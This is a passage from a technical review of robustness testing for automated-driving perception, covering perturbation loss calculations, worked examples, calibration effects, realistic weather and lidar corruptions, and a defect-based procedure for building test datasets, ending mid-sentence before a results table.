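In a cut-in, a vehicle in the neighbouring lane becomes the vehicle ahead, and a graph of a single moment can't show the whole change. Mühlenstädt and Bause mostly use graphs of single moments, although they mark vehicles that have changed lanes since the previous moment. They also describe how to join the graphs of several moments by giving each relation a time, so that a search could find cut-ins, but they leave this to future work. Braat and colleagues also use graphs of single moments.

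The graphs in the experiments also don't include weather or light, so they can't replace the category table. A team could add each pattern to the table as a yes-or-no category, since one scene may contain several patterns. It could then count how many separate recordings show, for example, a vehicle cutting in at night.

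## Calculating perturbation loss

Perturbation loss, the average fall in a network's confidence when a team alters the test images, can be calculated in more than one way.

The original formula comes from the 2018 paper on dependability metrics by Cheng and colleagues. The team needs a set of labelled images, a list of perturbations and a limit on their strength. The calculation has three steps:

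1. For each image, subtract the confidence on the original from the confidence on each altered copy.
2. Keep the most negative difference, which belongs to the perturbation that harms this image most.
3. Average these differences over all images.

As a formula:

M = (1/N) Σ<sub>x</sub> min<sub>i</sub> [f(T<sub>i</sub>(x, ε)) − f(x)]

Here N is the number of images, f(x) is the confidence in the correct answer for image x, T<sub>i</sub> is the i-th perturbation, and ε is the limit on its strength. In the paper's example, the most harmful of three perturbations reduces the confidence that an image shows a car from 0.91 to 0.69, so this image contributes −0.22.

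M is negative when the perturbations reduce performance, and values closer to zero are better. Because "perturbation loss" sounds like a positive number, from here on a loss of 0.22 means M = −0.22. Published figures may use either sign, so it helps to check the sign before comparing them.

M can also be positive. If every perturbation on the list raises the confidence for an image, as a change in contrast might, that image contributes a gain that offsets losses on other images. The team can prevent this by adding the unaltered image to the list, so that no image contributes more than zero.

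### A worked example

In an invented example, a team has three images with one car each and applies noise, fog and snow. The table shows the detector's confidence in each car:

| Image | Original | Noise | Fog | Snow | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 (snow) |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 (fog) |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.50 (snow) |
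| **Average fall** | | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The worst-case loss from the 2018 formula is 0.40. The average loss is 0.33 for snow and 0.12 each for noise and fog.

These numbers are easy to mistake for miss rates, which depend on the confidence threshold the vehicle's software uses to accept a detection. If the software accepts any detection with a confidence of at least 0.5, it misses the car in only one of the nine altered images, the snowy copy of image C. The miss rate is then one in three for snow and zero for noise and fog. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would make the software also miss the car in the snowy copy of image A, but would not change the perturbation loss.

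A detector can also have a small loss and miss every object in the altered images, because the loss measures how far the confidence falls, not whether it crosses the detection threshold. If another detector gives every car a confidence of 0.52 in the original images and 0.46 in the altered ones, its loss is only 0.06, but at a threshold of 0.5 it misses every car in the altered images.

### Worst case or average

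The worst-case loss is never smaller than the average loss for any one perturbation, because an image's largest fall is at least as large as its fall under that perturbation. The two are equal if that perturbation is the worst for every image. In the example, the difference between 0.40 and 0.33 comes entirely from image B, which fog harms more than snow.

Adding a perturbation to the list can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it, so a team that tries twenty perturbations will tend to report a higher loss than a team that tries three on the same network. Worst-case losses are comparable only if the images, perturbations and their severities are the same.

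The figure is also hard to interpret if the list mixes natural effects with deliberate attacks. In the car example, the most harmful perturbation was an attack, a change designed to mislead the network. Attacks can easily produce the worst result and hide the effect of the weather. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reviews standards including a German specification that treats robustness to attacks as a security concern and to natural corruption as a safety concern. A team that cares about both should calculate a separate loss for each.

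The nn-dependability-kit toolbox reports results for each perturbation separately. In the toolbox paper, Cheng and colleagues used seven perturbations to test a network trained on German traffic signs. Gaussian noise changed the classification of the "end of no overtaking" sign mentioned earlier. They then applied the perturbations to the whole dataset and plotted the average and maximum fall for each. The maximum for haze and fog was close to zero. They concluded that the network was robust against both but needed improvement against snow and a deliberate attack.

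The toolbox's maximum appears to be the largest fall among all images under one perturbation, whereas the 2018 formula takes the largest fall among all perturbations for one image. In the invented example, the toolbox's maximum for snow would be 0.50, which comes from image C alone. A maximum near zero is stronger evidence than an average near zero, because no image in the dataset lost much confidence at that severity. The sign with noise is much weaker evidence about the network as a whole, since it may have been chosen as a striking illustration.

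The road-tunnel detector that Sahu and colleagues tested had an average loss of 95 percent. Since confidence cannot exceed 100 percent, the detector's average confidence on the altered images used to calculate that loss was at most 5 percent. With a detection threshold of 50 percent, it could have detected the object in at most one in ten of those images, because a larger share would have raised the average above 5 percent. A loss this large therefore implies a high miss rate, but most losses are too small to support that conclusion.

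A worst-case loss might not have distinguished the two retrained networks that the tunnel developers had to choose between, one more robust to weather and the other to sensor noise. If the first lost 0.10 under fog and 0.40 under noise on every image, and the second lost 0.40 under fog and 0.10 under noise, both would have a worst-case loss of 0.40.

### Setting the severity

The 2018 formula uses one symbol, ε, for the strength of every perturbation, but the perturbations have no common unit. Noise is measured by its standard deviation in pixel values, rotation by its angle, and fog perhaps by visibility in metres. Each perturbation therefore needs its own setting, and a reported loss means little without these settings.

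The severity of a perturbation can matter more than its type. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports a segmentation score of 0.66 for unaltered images. Under Gaussian noise, the score averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.64 to 0.23, probably because the noise varied in strength. The score therefore fell by between 0.02 and 0.43. Under compression artefacts, it ranged only from 0.62 to 0.56.

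Using the wrong scale for pixel values can also make the result meaningless. Some networks take pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is clearly visible on the first scale but invisible on the second. If a team mistakenly adds this noise to values from 0 to 255, the loss will be close to zero and the network will look robust. In March 2019, Cheng opened an issue in the toolbox's code repository, hosted under the name dependable-ai, asking for perturbation loss to support both input ranges. A team should look at some of the altered images before trusting a low loss, whatever software it uses.

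Testing several severities is usually better than testing one. The team can plot the loss against severity to see whether confidence falls gradually or suddenly. The team can also look for the lowest severity at which the network's answer becomes wrong. Wang and colleagues describe measures of this kind, which average the smallest harmful change for each image across the images.

For driving, a threshold severity can be easier to use than a loss. Suppose a detector first misses a car when synthetic fog reduces visibility to 80 metres, and the ODD allows driving only when visibility is above 150 metres. The team can compare these two distances directly if the synthetic fog resembles real fog of the same visibility. But testing only a few severities gives an upper limit on the threshold, because an untested, weaker setting might also cause a miss.

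### Detectors with many outputs

Cheng and colleagues write the formula for a network with a single output, where larger values are better, and note that it extends easily to several outputs. For a classifier, the team uses the confidence in the labelled class. If it used the confidence in the class the network originally chose, a network that confidently misclassifies a van as a car, and still does so in fog, would have almost no loss.

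An object detector returns many boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so the team first has to decide which box belongs to which object. For a related measure, which covers parts of an image to see what a detector relies on, Cheng and colleagues take the highest confidence in the correct class among all boxes that overlap the true box sufficiently. The same rule works for perturbation loss:

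1. For each labelled object in the original image, find the boxes that overlap it by at least a set amount, such as an IoU of 0.5.
2. Take the highest confidence in the correct class among these boxes, or zero if there are none.
3. Do the same for each altered copy, and subtract.
4. Keep the largest fall for each object and average over all objects.

Many detectors discard boxes with low confidence before returning their output. If the cut-off is 0.25, a fall from 0.30 to 0.24 counts as a fall from 0.30 to zero, so the team should lower the cut-off for this calculation. The overlap rule can also create a sudden drop. If fog shifts the predicted box for a car so that its IoU falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the confidence recorded for the car drops to zero, even if the detector still gives the box a confidence of 0.90. If a perturbation rotates or shifts the image, the team must transform the true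 boxes in the same way.

Objects that the detector already misses in the original images lower the average loss, because their confidence cannot fall. Suppose a detector finds half the objects with a confidence of 0.9 and misses the rest. If snow reduces 0.9 to 0.5, the average loss is 0.2 over all objects but 0.4 over the detected ones. A detector that misses more objects in the original images can therefore have a lower loss. The team can avoid this by averaging only over objects found in the originals and reporting the original miss rate separately.

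The calculation also ignores false positives, because it starts from labelled objects. If snow makes the detector report pedestrians on an empty road, the perturbation loss doesn't change.

### Falls in other performance scores

Many researchers measure how far a performance score falls instead of using confidence. Wang and colleagues cite a definition of robustness as the difference between a system's correctness with and without perturbations. Correctness can be measured by accuracy, precision, the miss rate or another standard score. For detectors, researchers usually use average precision and the FNR.

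These scores can respond quite differently to the same change in a detector's output:

| Effect of the perturbation | Perturbation loss | Average precision | FNR at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confidences fall by half | Large | Unchanged | Rises sharply |
| Correct detections fall from 0.95 to 0.60, all false ones stay below 0.40 | Large | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Correct detections fall from 0.52 to 0.48 | Small | Little or no change | Rises sharply |
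| Many confident false detections appear | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |

Average precision is the same in the first two rows because it depends on the order of the detections, and the correct ones keep their ranks. It measures how well a detector could perform if the team chose a suitable threshold for the altered images. A vehicle usually has to use the same threshold in clear weather and fog, so the FNR at that threshold is closer to what would happen on the road.

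A fall in a score can be absolute or relative. Relative corruption error is the average fall in a score under perturbation divided by the original score. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, report it for nine detectors tested on altered nuScenes data. Four of them show how much the choice matters:

| Detector | Sensors | Original mAP | Average altered mAP | Fall in points | Relative corruption error |
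|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.69 | 22.99 | 4.7 | 16.95% |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.65 | 22.12 | 19.5 | 46.89% |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.45 | 61.35 | 7.1 | 10.36% |
| MambaFusion | Both | 74.9 | 68.5 | 6.4 | 8.55% |

PointPillars has the smallest fall in points of the nine detectors because its original score is low, but it has only the seventh-lowest relative error. Neither measure shows the most important difference, which is that MambaFusion scores about three times as high as PointPillars on the altered data. A team should therefore always report the original and altered scores along with the fall.

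The relative errors are also averages over different sets of corruptions. Noise in camera images does not affect a detector that uses only lidar, so the lidar detectors have results for 17 of the 21 corruptions, the camera detectors for 8, and the detectors that use both for all 21. It is therefore not quite fair to compare BEVFormer with MambaFusion on this measure. They can be compared under snow, where BEVFormer falls to 5.73 and MambaFusion to 65.2.

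As with confidence, the average loss does not show the worst case. MambaFusion drops 6.4 points on average, but 28.9 points when the lidar loses part of its field of view.

Relative changes are less suitable for the FNR, because they make a small increase look large when the original rate is low. An increase from 1 to 3 percent triples the rate, while an increase from 20 to 40 percent only doubles it but adds ten times as many misses. In the stop-sign experiment by Sahu and Carlan, the increase was alarming in both absolute and relative terms, as the FNR rose by 29 percentage points to almost ten times its original value.

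### How poor calibration distorts the loss

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the network is right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Many networks are overconfident, which can make their perturbation loss look better or worse than it should.

A simple two-class classifier calculates a score for each class. Its confidence in the correct class is 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z is the correct class's score minus the other's. If z is 4 for an original image and 1 for a foggy copy, the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.73, a loss of 0.25. If a developer then multiplies all the scores by four, the differences become 16 and 4, and the confidence falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.98, a loss of 0.02. The classifier still gives the same answer for every image, so it is no more robust than before.

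If the fog makes the network choose the wrong class, multiplying the scores increases the loss. When z falls from 4 to −1, the loss is 0.71 before the multiplication and 0.98 after it. Overconfidence therefore makes a loss smaller if the answer remains correct and larger if it becomes wrong. In the extreme case, where every confidence is 0 or 1, the average loss for one perturbation equals the fall in accuracy.

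The measure can also favour a network that stays confident when it is wrong. Suppose two networks classify every original image correctly with a confidence of 0.95, and both are right on only 60 percent of the foggy copies. On those copies, the first network still has a confidence of 0.95 in every answer, while the second has a confidence of 0.60, which matches its accuracy. With two classes, the average confidence in the correct class is 0.59 for the first network and 0.52 for the second, so their losses are 0.36 and 0.43. The first network looks more robust, but the second is more useful because the planning software could slow down when confidence drops.

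Before comparing two networks, the team can calibrate both on separate labelled images, for example by rescaling their scores. This removes differences like those caused by multiplying the scores by four. But calibration on clear images may not hold in fog, so the team should check it on altered images too. The team would also be wise to report how many answers became wrong, since rescaling does not affect that number in a two-class network with a threshold of 0.5.

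### Which measure to use

The FNR on the altered images is the best choice when the detector's threshold is fixed and the result supports a decision about using the vehicle. Some requirements are also written as FNR limits, so a team could check directly whether SMIRK, for example, still meets its limit in synthetic fog. False positives need their own limit. Average precision is better for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, and relative corruption error helps when the detectors' scores on the unaltered images differ widely.

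Confidence loss is most useful during development because it can reveal a problem before the detector misses anything. With 50 objects, the miss rate can only change in steps of 2 percentage points. If a detector finds all 50 in both the original and the foggy images, the miss rate stays at zero, but the confidence may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.55. Developers can also sort the images by loss and look at the worst ones. fortiss' *Software nn-dependabilit-kit* describes the toolbox as built on PyTorch, a common neural network library, with most functions easy to adapt to other libraries.

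None of these measures directly shows how a perturbation would affect driving. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* also tested driving systems in simulators. Poisson noise and false colours both reduced the average segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.50, but in one of the simulators the driving system succeeded in 100 percent of runs with Poisson noise and only 24 percent with false colours. This difference is not surprising, because the segmentation scores came from a separate task, but it is a reason to test the whole system as well.

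The timing of a drop in confidence also matters, and an average over separate images does not show it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests in which a real vehicle approached a stop sign partly hidden by a person. In one test, the average confidence dropped sharply even though the vehicle was getting closer. The paper warns that even a temporary drop like this could lead the vehicle to stop braking. For video, a team should therefore plot confidence against distance for the original and altered recordings, and look for drops within the vehicle's stopping distance.

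## Choosing perturbations and checking them against real conditions

A large perturbation loss matters only if the vehicle will encounter conditions similar to the perturbation that caused it. A network may lose half its confidence when an engineer swaps the red and blue channels of an image, but this does not help anyone decide whether the car should be allowed to drive in rain.

Even long published lists of perturbations are a risky starting point, because they can omit important conditions. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* started from 2,943 search results and compiled 38 categories of image perturbation from 20 sources. The list includes five kinds of noise, zigzag lines and false colours, but no rain. In the paper's own test on computer-generated streets, a segmentation network's IoU fell from 0.66 in sunshine to 0.385 in rain.

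### Starting from causes

A team can avoid such gaps by listing what could degrade the sensor data within the ODD, and only then looking for perturbations that imitate it. For a camera and a lidar on a rural road, the list might begin like this:

| Cause | Perturbation | Strength in service |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast that falls with distance | Visibility in metres |
| Rain or snow in the air | Streaks, flakes, stray lidar points | Millimetres per hour |
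| Drops or dirt on the glass | Blurred or opaque patches | Share of the image covered |
| Movement during the exposure | Motion blur | Length of the blur in pixels |
| Low light | Darker image with electronic noise | Noise in night images from the same camera |
| Lidar fault or interference | Missing or false points | Share of points lost or added |

One kind of weather may need several perturbations. Hsiang and Chen (2024), in *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, add raindrops on the windscreen to their simulated weather, because a camera behind the glass records the road through them. A test that simulates falling rain but leaves the windscreen dry omits this effect.

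Lidar needs its own list of perturbations. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses fog, snow and wet ground as atmospheric corruptions. Its sensor corruptions are crosstalk (interference between lidar signals), incomplete echoes, and a change to a different lidar model, none of which has a counterpart in a list written for cameras. A team that replaces its lidar halfway through a project will face the change of model even in clear weather.

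Developers can use the same reasoning to remove perturbations from the list. Testing with synthetic snow would have been a waste of time for the road tunnel described earlier. The developers of that system chose their network based on the results with sensor noise.

### Setting severities that occur in service

Some blur severities can be calculated from the camera's exposure time and the motion in the scene. If SMIRK's camera has an exposure of 20 milliseconds, a pedestrian 10 metres away who crosses at 1.5 metres per second moves 3 centimetres during the exposure, or about 3 pixels in the image. A car turning at 20 degrees per second smears the image by about 6 pixels. A test with 30 pixels of blur would therefore reveal little about ordinary driving with this camera.

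Weather severities need a physical unit too. Hsiang and Chen give rainfall of 20 millimetres per hour as an example of a condition a simulator should reproduce, and they criticize weather settings in game engines that don't correspond to any measurable quantity. For fog, a common definition of visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent. With a visibility of 150 metres, a car keeps about 37 percent of its contrast at 50 metres but only 14 percent at 100 metres. A perturbation that lowers contrast equally across the image will make near cars too faint or distant ones too clear.

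In many benchmarks, severity is set by eye instead. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations*, the researchers strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This keeps the scenes understandable, but level 3 snow does not correspond to any particular snowfall.

Averaging over such levels makes the result even harder to interpret. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) averages its results for 27 lidar and camera corruptions over five severity levels. Each level gets equal weight, although the heaviest fog may be far rarer than the lightest. A team can use the average to compare detectors, but needs the result at the limit of the ODD to make a decision about the vehicle.

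### Whether a person could still give the correct answer

A perturbation has to leave the correct label unchanged. From the 38 categories, the researchers removed rotation, shear, reflection and two methods based on generative models, because the altered images could be unrealistic or leave even a human driver without a valid command. They also dropped zoom blur, leaving 32 categories, because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image and was too slow for simulators running at 20 and 30 frames per second.

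They kept shifts of the whole image, which are a doubtful case. With shifted images, a lane-keeping network completed only 20 percent of its runs in one simulator, the worst result of all. But a sideways shift moves the lane within the image, so a network that steers towards the lane's apparent position is responding correctly to its input. The result is therefore poor evidence that the network is fragile, though it is useful evidence about a camera that has slipped in its mount.

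The simplest check is to have people label some altered images without seeing the originals. They should label each object, because a small pedestrian can vanish from a scene that is otherwise easy to make out. At 80 metres, SMIRK's pedestrian is only 19 pixels high, and a few synthetic snowflakes can cover most of it. Lidar data is hard to judge by eye, but a program can count the points left on each object, since no detector can find an object from its shape if it has no points.

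The average loss should exclude objects that people can no longer find, but the team shouldn't simply delete them, because a pedestrian hidden by real fog would still be on the road. The perturbation severity at which people start to miss pedestrians can help the team set the limits of the ODD, or the speed at which the car may drive in poor visibility.

### Deliberately crafted noise

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, distinguish the crafted noise used in attacks from common corruptions, which arise without anyone trying to fool the network. Crafted noise often passes the label check because a person may not notice it, but this does not make it likely on the road.

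A team can estimate how often fog occurs, but crafted noise depends on whether somebody has the motive and access to introduce it. This is another reason to keep results for crafted noise separate from those for weather.

### Near-duplicates

Gaussian and Poisson noise have different formulas but may test almost the same weakness. Duplicates like these cost computing time and can distort an average. In an invented example, a team tests two networks with three kinds of noise and one kind of fog:

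| | Loss under each noise | Loss under fog | Average of all four | Average of noise and fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Network B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Network A looks better only because noise is counted three times. The worst-case loss is less sensitive to this, since adding a near-duplicate perturbation rarely changes the maximum by much.

Laugros and colleagues measure the duplication by training networks. They train one network with perturbation 1 added to its images, another with perturbation 2, and a third with neither. Then they calculate what share of its clean accuracy each network keeps under each perturbation. The overlapping score is

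O = max{0, ½ (G<sub>12</sub>/G<sub>22</sub> + G<sub>21</sub>/G<sub>11</sub>)}

where G<sub>12</sub> is the amount by which training with perturbation 1 raises the share kept under perturbation 2. Suppose the ordinary network keeps 60 percent of its accuracy under Poisson noise. Training with Poisson noise raises this to 90 percent, and training with Gaussian noise to 84 percent, so the first ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. If the ratio in the other direction is also 0.8, the overlap is 0.8. Identical perturbations score 1 and unrelated ones 0.

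In ImageNet-C, a widely used set of 15 corruptions for testing image classifiers, the score showed that three noises, four blurs and pixelation overlapped most with the rest of the set. These eight corruptions make up more than half the set. The error score of ANT, a classifier trained to resist corruptions, improved by 21 points on these eight and by only 5 on the other seven, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

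The score can also show which corruptions are missing from a list. Two corruptions that Laugros and colleagues tried had no overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One covers the edge of the image and the other covers a random square, much as dirt on a lens would. Three of the four classifiers known for their robustness on ImageNet-C did worse than a standard network on both corruptions.

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives a looser rule, that no corruption should overlap with the rest much more than the others do. Hsiang and Chen set a similarity threshold and keep one representative of each similar group. A stricter limit on similarity shortens the test but can make it miss more.

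Calculating all the scores for ImageNet-C required training thirty networks, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. A team could start with less computation by testing its existing detector under two perturbations and comparing the losses object by object. If both cause similar losses on the same objects, one of them is probably enough for routine tests. A perturbation that represents a condition named in the ODD should stay on the list anyway, because someone will ask for its result.

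### Do component failures predict driving failures?

The perturbation study tested two driving assistance systems. SegFormer, a segmentation network, assigned a class to every pixel in images from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated dataset. DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, kept a car in its lane in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five levels of perturbation severity, so each success rate below comes from 50 runs. Without perturbations, it completed every road in both simulators.

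| Perturbation | Segmentation IoU | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |

Snow hardly affected the segmentation but caused 35 of 50 runs in Udacity to fail. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, tied for the lowest average IoU of all the perturbations but caused only two failures in 100 runs.

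Across all 31 perturbation settings with results for both systems, the correlation between average IoU and driving success is 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car. In this study, the segmentation score did not help predict which perturbations would make the car fail.

That does not prove that perception failures are harmless. DAVE-2 did not use SegFormer's output, and the two networks were trained on different images for different tasks. The IoU is also an average over classes, most of which matter little for staying in a lane. Success rates in the two simulators had a correlation of only 0.30, and the researchers suspect that the simulators' different vehicle physics contributed. To find out whether a component's failures cause driving failures, a team would have to record both in the same runs, with the component installed in the driving system. Until then, a team should not use a ranking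 of perturbations from one network to choose which ones to test on another.

### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a direct comparison. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, at severity 3 of 5. They then tested the same networks on ACDC, whose real images show similar places in fog, rain, snow and at night. The correlations between the networks' scores were:

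| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic snow therefore worked well for ranking networks, although it looked different from real snow. Synthetic fog worked badly, and overlaying pictures of frost on the image was a better guide to real fog. A perturbation's name and appearance are thus poor evidence of what it tests. The result for night is less surprising, because changing the brightness doesn't add headlights or reflections.

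Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to go out and capture such conditions, which is too strong a conclusion for a safety decision. The correlation would be perfect even if synthetic snow lowered every network's score by 5 points and real snow lowered it by 30, so it can help in choosing between networks but not in estimating a miss rate. It also compares scores rather than drops in score, and a network that is better in general will tend to score higher on both sets, whether or not the synthetic weather is realistic.

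Another comparison suggests that real weather is harder to recognize than synthetic damage. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a detector's internal activity to recognize degraded images. When comparing a degraded image with a clean one, the monitor ranked the degraded image higher 97 percent of the time for the strongest synthetic corruptions and at least 84 percent for the weakest; guessing would give 50 percent. On real images from a bad-weather dataset, the figure was 69 percent for heavy snow, 77 percent for dense fog and 79 percent for heavy rain. Part of the gap may arise because each synthetic image has a clean version of the same scene, while the real images show different scenes.

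When Becker and colleagues added synthetic weather to the training images, the three figures rose to 72, 82 and 87 percent. Training on synthetic weather can evidently help with real weather, but synthetic weather has to meet a higher standard to be valid for testing. Even crude perturbations can teach a network to rely less on fine texture, while a test has to get the size of the effect right.

As with simulated scenes, a team can check this against a modest number of real recordings. Suppose a detector misses 8 percent of cars and 20 percent of pedestrians in real fog with a visibility of 150 metres. In synthetic fog set to the same visibility, it misses 7 percent of cars and 6 percent of pedestrians. The synthetic fog is a reasonable substitute for real fog when testing car detection, but it makes pedestrians far too easy to detect. Making the fog denser until the overall miss rates agree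 would hide this mismatch, so the team should compare miss rates separately for each class and distance.

### Five detectors in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

Testing on real bad weather avoids the question of whether a perturbation is realistic, but the weather is rarely the only thing that changes. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* trains five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. It then measures their mAP for cars, buses, trucks and people on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and, without further training, on 3,134 ACDC images. The Weather Robustness Index (WRI) is the average mAP over the four ACDC conditions divided by the mAP on the clear images.

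| Detector | Clear mAP | Fall in fog | Fall in rain | Fall in snow | Fall at night | WRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 0.726 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 0.748 |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 0.747 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 0.804 |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.686 |

Night was the worst condition for every detector, and DETR had both the largest fall (62.9 percent) and the lowest WRI. As with relative corruption error, the scores also matter, because Faster R-CNN had the highest WRI but YOLO11m scored higher on ACDC (0.51 compared with 0.45).

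The fog results cast doubt on the whole comparison. Three detectors scored at least as well in fog as on clear days, and the formula counts any improvement as a fall of zero. Fog is unlikely to be harmless, so the datasets must differ in other ways that affect the score. For example, the clear BDD100K test images contain about 11 labelled cars each, and the ACDC images between 4 and 5. Less crowded streets, or fewer labels on small and distant cars, could make the ACDC images easier and hide some of the effect of fog. Different roads and cameras could equally make them harder and exaggerate the effect of night.

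Rare classes also strongly affect the results, because mAP gives each of the four classes equal weight. The fog images contain 23 buses and the night images 22 trucks, and each YOLO detector found five of those trucks. If mAP covered only cars and people, it would fall at night by 39 percent instead of 63 for DETR, and by 27 percent instead of 54 for YOLO11m. Darkness still makes detection much worse, but the size of the overall drop depends heavily on a few dozen vehicles.

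Isolating the effect of the weather would require clear daytime images from the same cameras and roads as the bad-weather images. Night images from BDD100K itself would also be a useful control.

In the study, the gap between confidence and actual correctness stayed below 3 percentage points for the YOLO detectors in every condition, but for DETR it was 44 points on clear days and 58 at night. Confidence loss therefore means something different for DETR, and misses are a better basis for comparing it with a YOLO detector.

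### Lidar: the detector, the object and the severity

A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should trouble it much less than a camera. Lost and false points are a different matter. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tested two detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND, on the datasets KITTI and ONCE. They used six synthetic corruptions: fewer points, extra points, inaccurate positions, random clutter, rain and snow. The average precision of the original detectors, before and after corruption, was:

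| Object | PointRCNN on KITTI | SECOND on KITTI | PointRCNN on ONCE | SECOND on ONCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 80.7 → 61.0 | 81.6 → 62.2 | 43.8 → 25.0 | 68.7 → 35.9 |
| Pedestrian | 54.8 → 43.9 | 51.2 → 36.9 | 5.0 → 4.2 | 27.6 → 16.6 |
| Cyclist | 71.1 → 47.9 | 66.7 → 45.3 | 26.4 → 16.5 | 52.5 → 29.6 |

On KITTI, both detectors lost the most on cyclists, about a third of their score. On ONCE, they lost the most on cars, between 43 and 48 percent. The sensor may be one reason for this difference, but the datasets also differ in their scenes and scoring rules. PointRCNN's drop for pedestrians on ONCE is very small only because its original score was low.

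The loss also grew with distance. SECOND's score for cars on ONCE fell by 35 percent within 30 metres, 53 percent between 30 and 50 metres, and 61 percent beyond that. Distant objects reflect few points to begin with, so losing any makes them disproportionately harder to detect.

Han and colleagues applied all six corruptions at severity 4 of 5 and scored them together, so their figures don't distinguish the effect of snow from that of clutter, or the effect of heavy snow from that of light snow. *FIND* (2026) tested lidar detectors at several severities and found larger falls in performance at higher ones. None of the weather in Han and colleagues' test was real, which they list as a limitation.

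They also trained smaller versions of the detectors on the same six corruptions at the same severity. For SECOND on KITTI, this reduced the fall in the pedestrian score from 14.3 to 7.3 points, but mostly because the score on clean data dropped from 51.2 to 45.0. The score on corrupted data rose by less than one point. A detector's developers may have trained it on the perturbations a team plans to use, so the team should ask which ones they used and include at least one realistic perturbation they did not.

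## Using both measures on one dataset, and whether they find more faults

Scenario coverage and perturbation loss both point to data that a team could add to a test dataset, such as images for an empty cell or copies of existing images with synthetic snow. A team that uses both has to decide which additions to keep and when it has enough. Sahu and Carlan propose a procedure for this and try it on two components, one for stop signs and one for railway tracks. They adapted the procedure from defect-based software testing, in which testers list common programming mistakes, such as division by zero, and write tests that would reveal them.

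### Good and adequate test datasets

Sahu and Carlan call a test dataset good if its difficult inputs expose faults in the component. They call it adequate if it exposes faults of every safety-critical class that the team has identified. A dataset full of snowy images that the component gets wrong is good, but it is not adequate if the team has also listed vulnerability to noise as a class and none of the images are noisy.

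Adequacy in this sense depends on the list of fault classes, much as scenario coverage depends on the list of categories. Sahu and Carlan leave it to safety engineers to argue which classes are safety-critical. Taken literally, the definition also means that no dataset could be adequate for a component without faults, because there would be nothing to expose. It makes more sense to ask whether the dataset would expose a fault of each class if the component had one.

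### The four steps

The procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a measure or method, and identify the class of fault it addresses.
2. Apply it to the dataset. If the result misses the target, add data.
3. Run the component on the added data. If its performance falls, the new data have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another measure, to find faults of a different class.

The targets in step 2 come from the system's safety requirements. In step 3, the team can set a minimum fall in performance and discard additions that cause a smaller one, which keeps the dataset small.

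Sahu and Carlan use the measures in nn-dependability-kit. They measure scenario coverage while preparing the data and perturbation loss while training the network. During testing, they look for combinations of neuron activity that the dataset doesn't produce. Finally, they add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each new input while the component is in use and rejects unfamiliar ones. If the monitor accepts an input and the component gets it wrong, the team can use that input in the next version of the test dataset.

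### Stop signs

Sahu and Carlan added the synthetic snow described in the first section because the stop-sign component's ODD included all weather. They also added crafted noise with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the network towards a wrong answer. Here the aim was to make the component mistake other signs for stop signs. For a third test, they generated images that produced the missing combinations of neuron activity. The results were:

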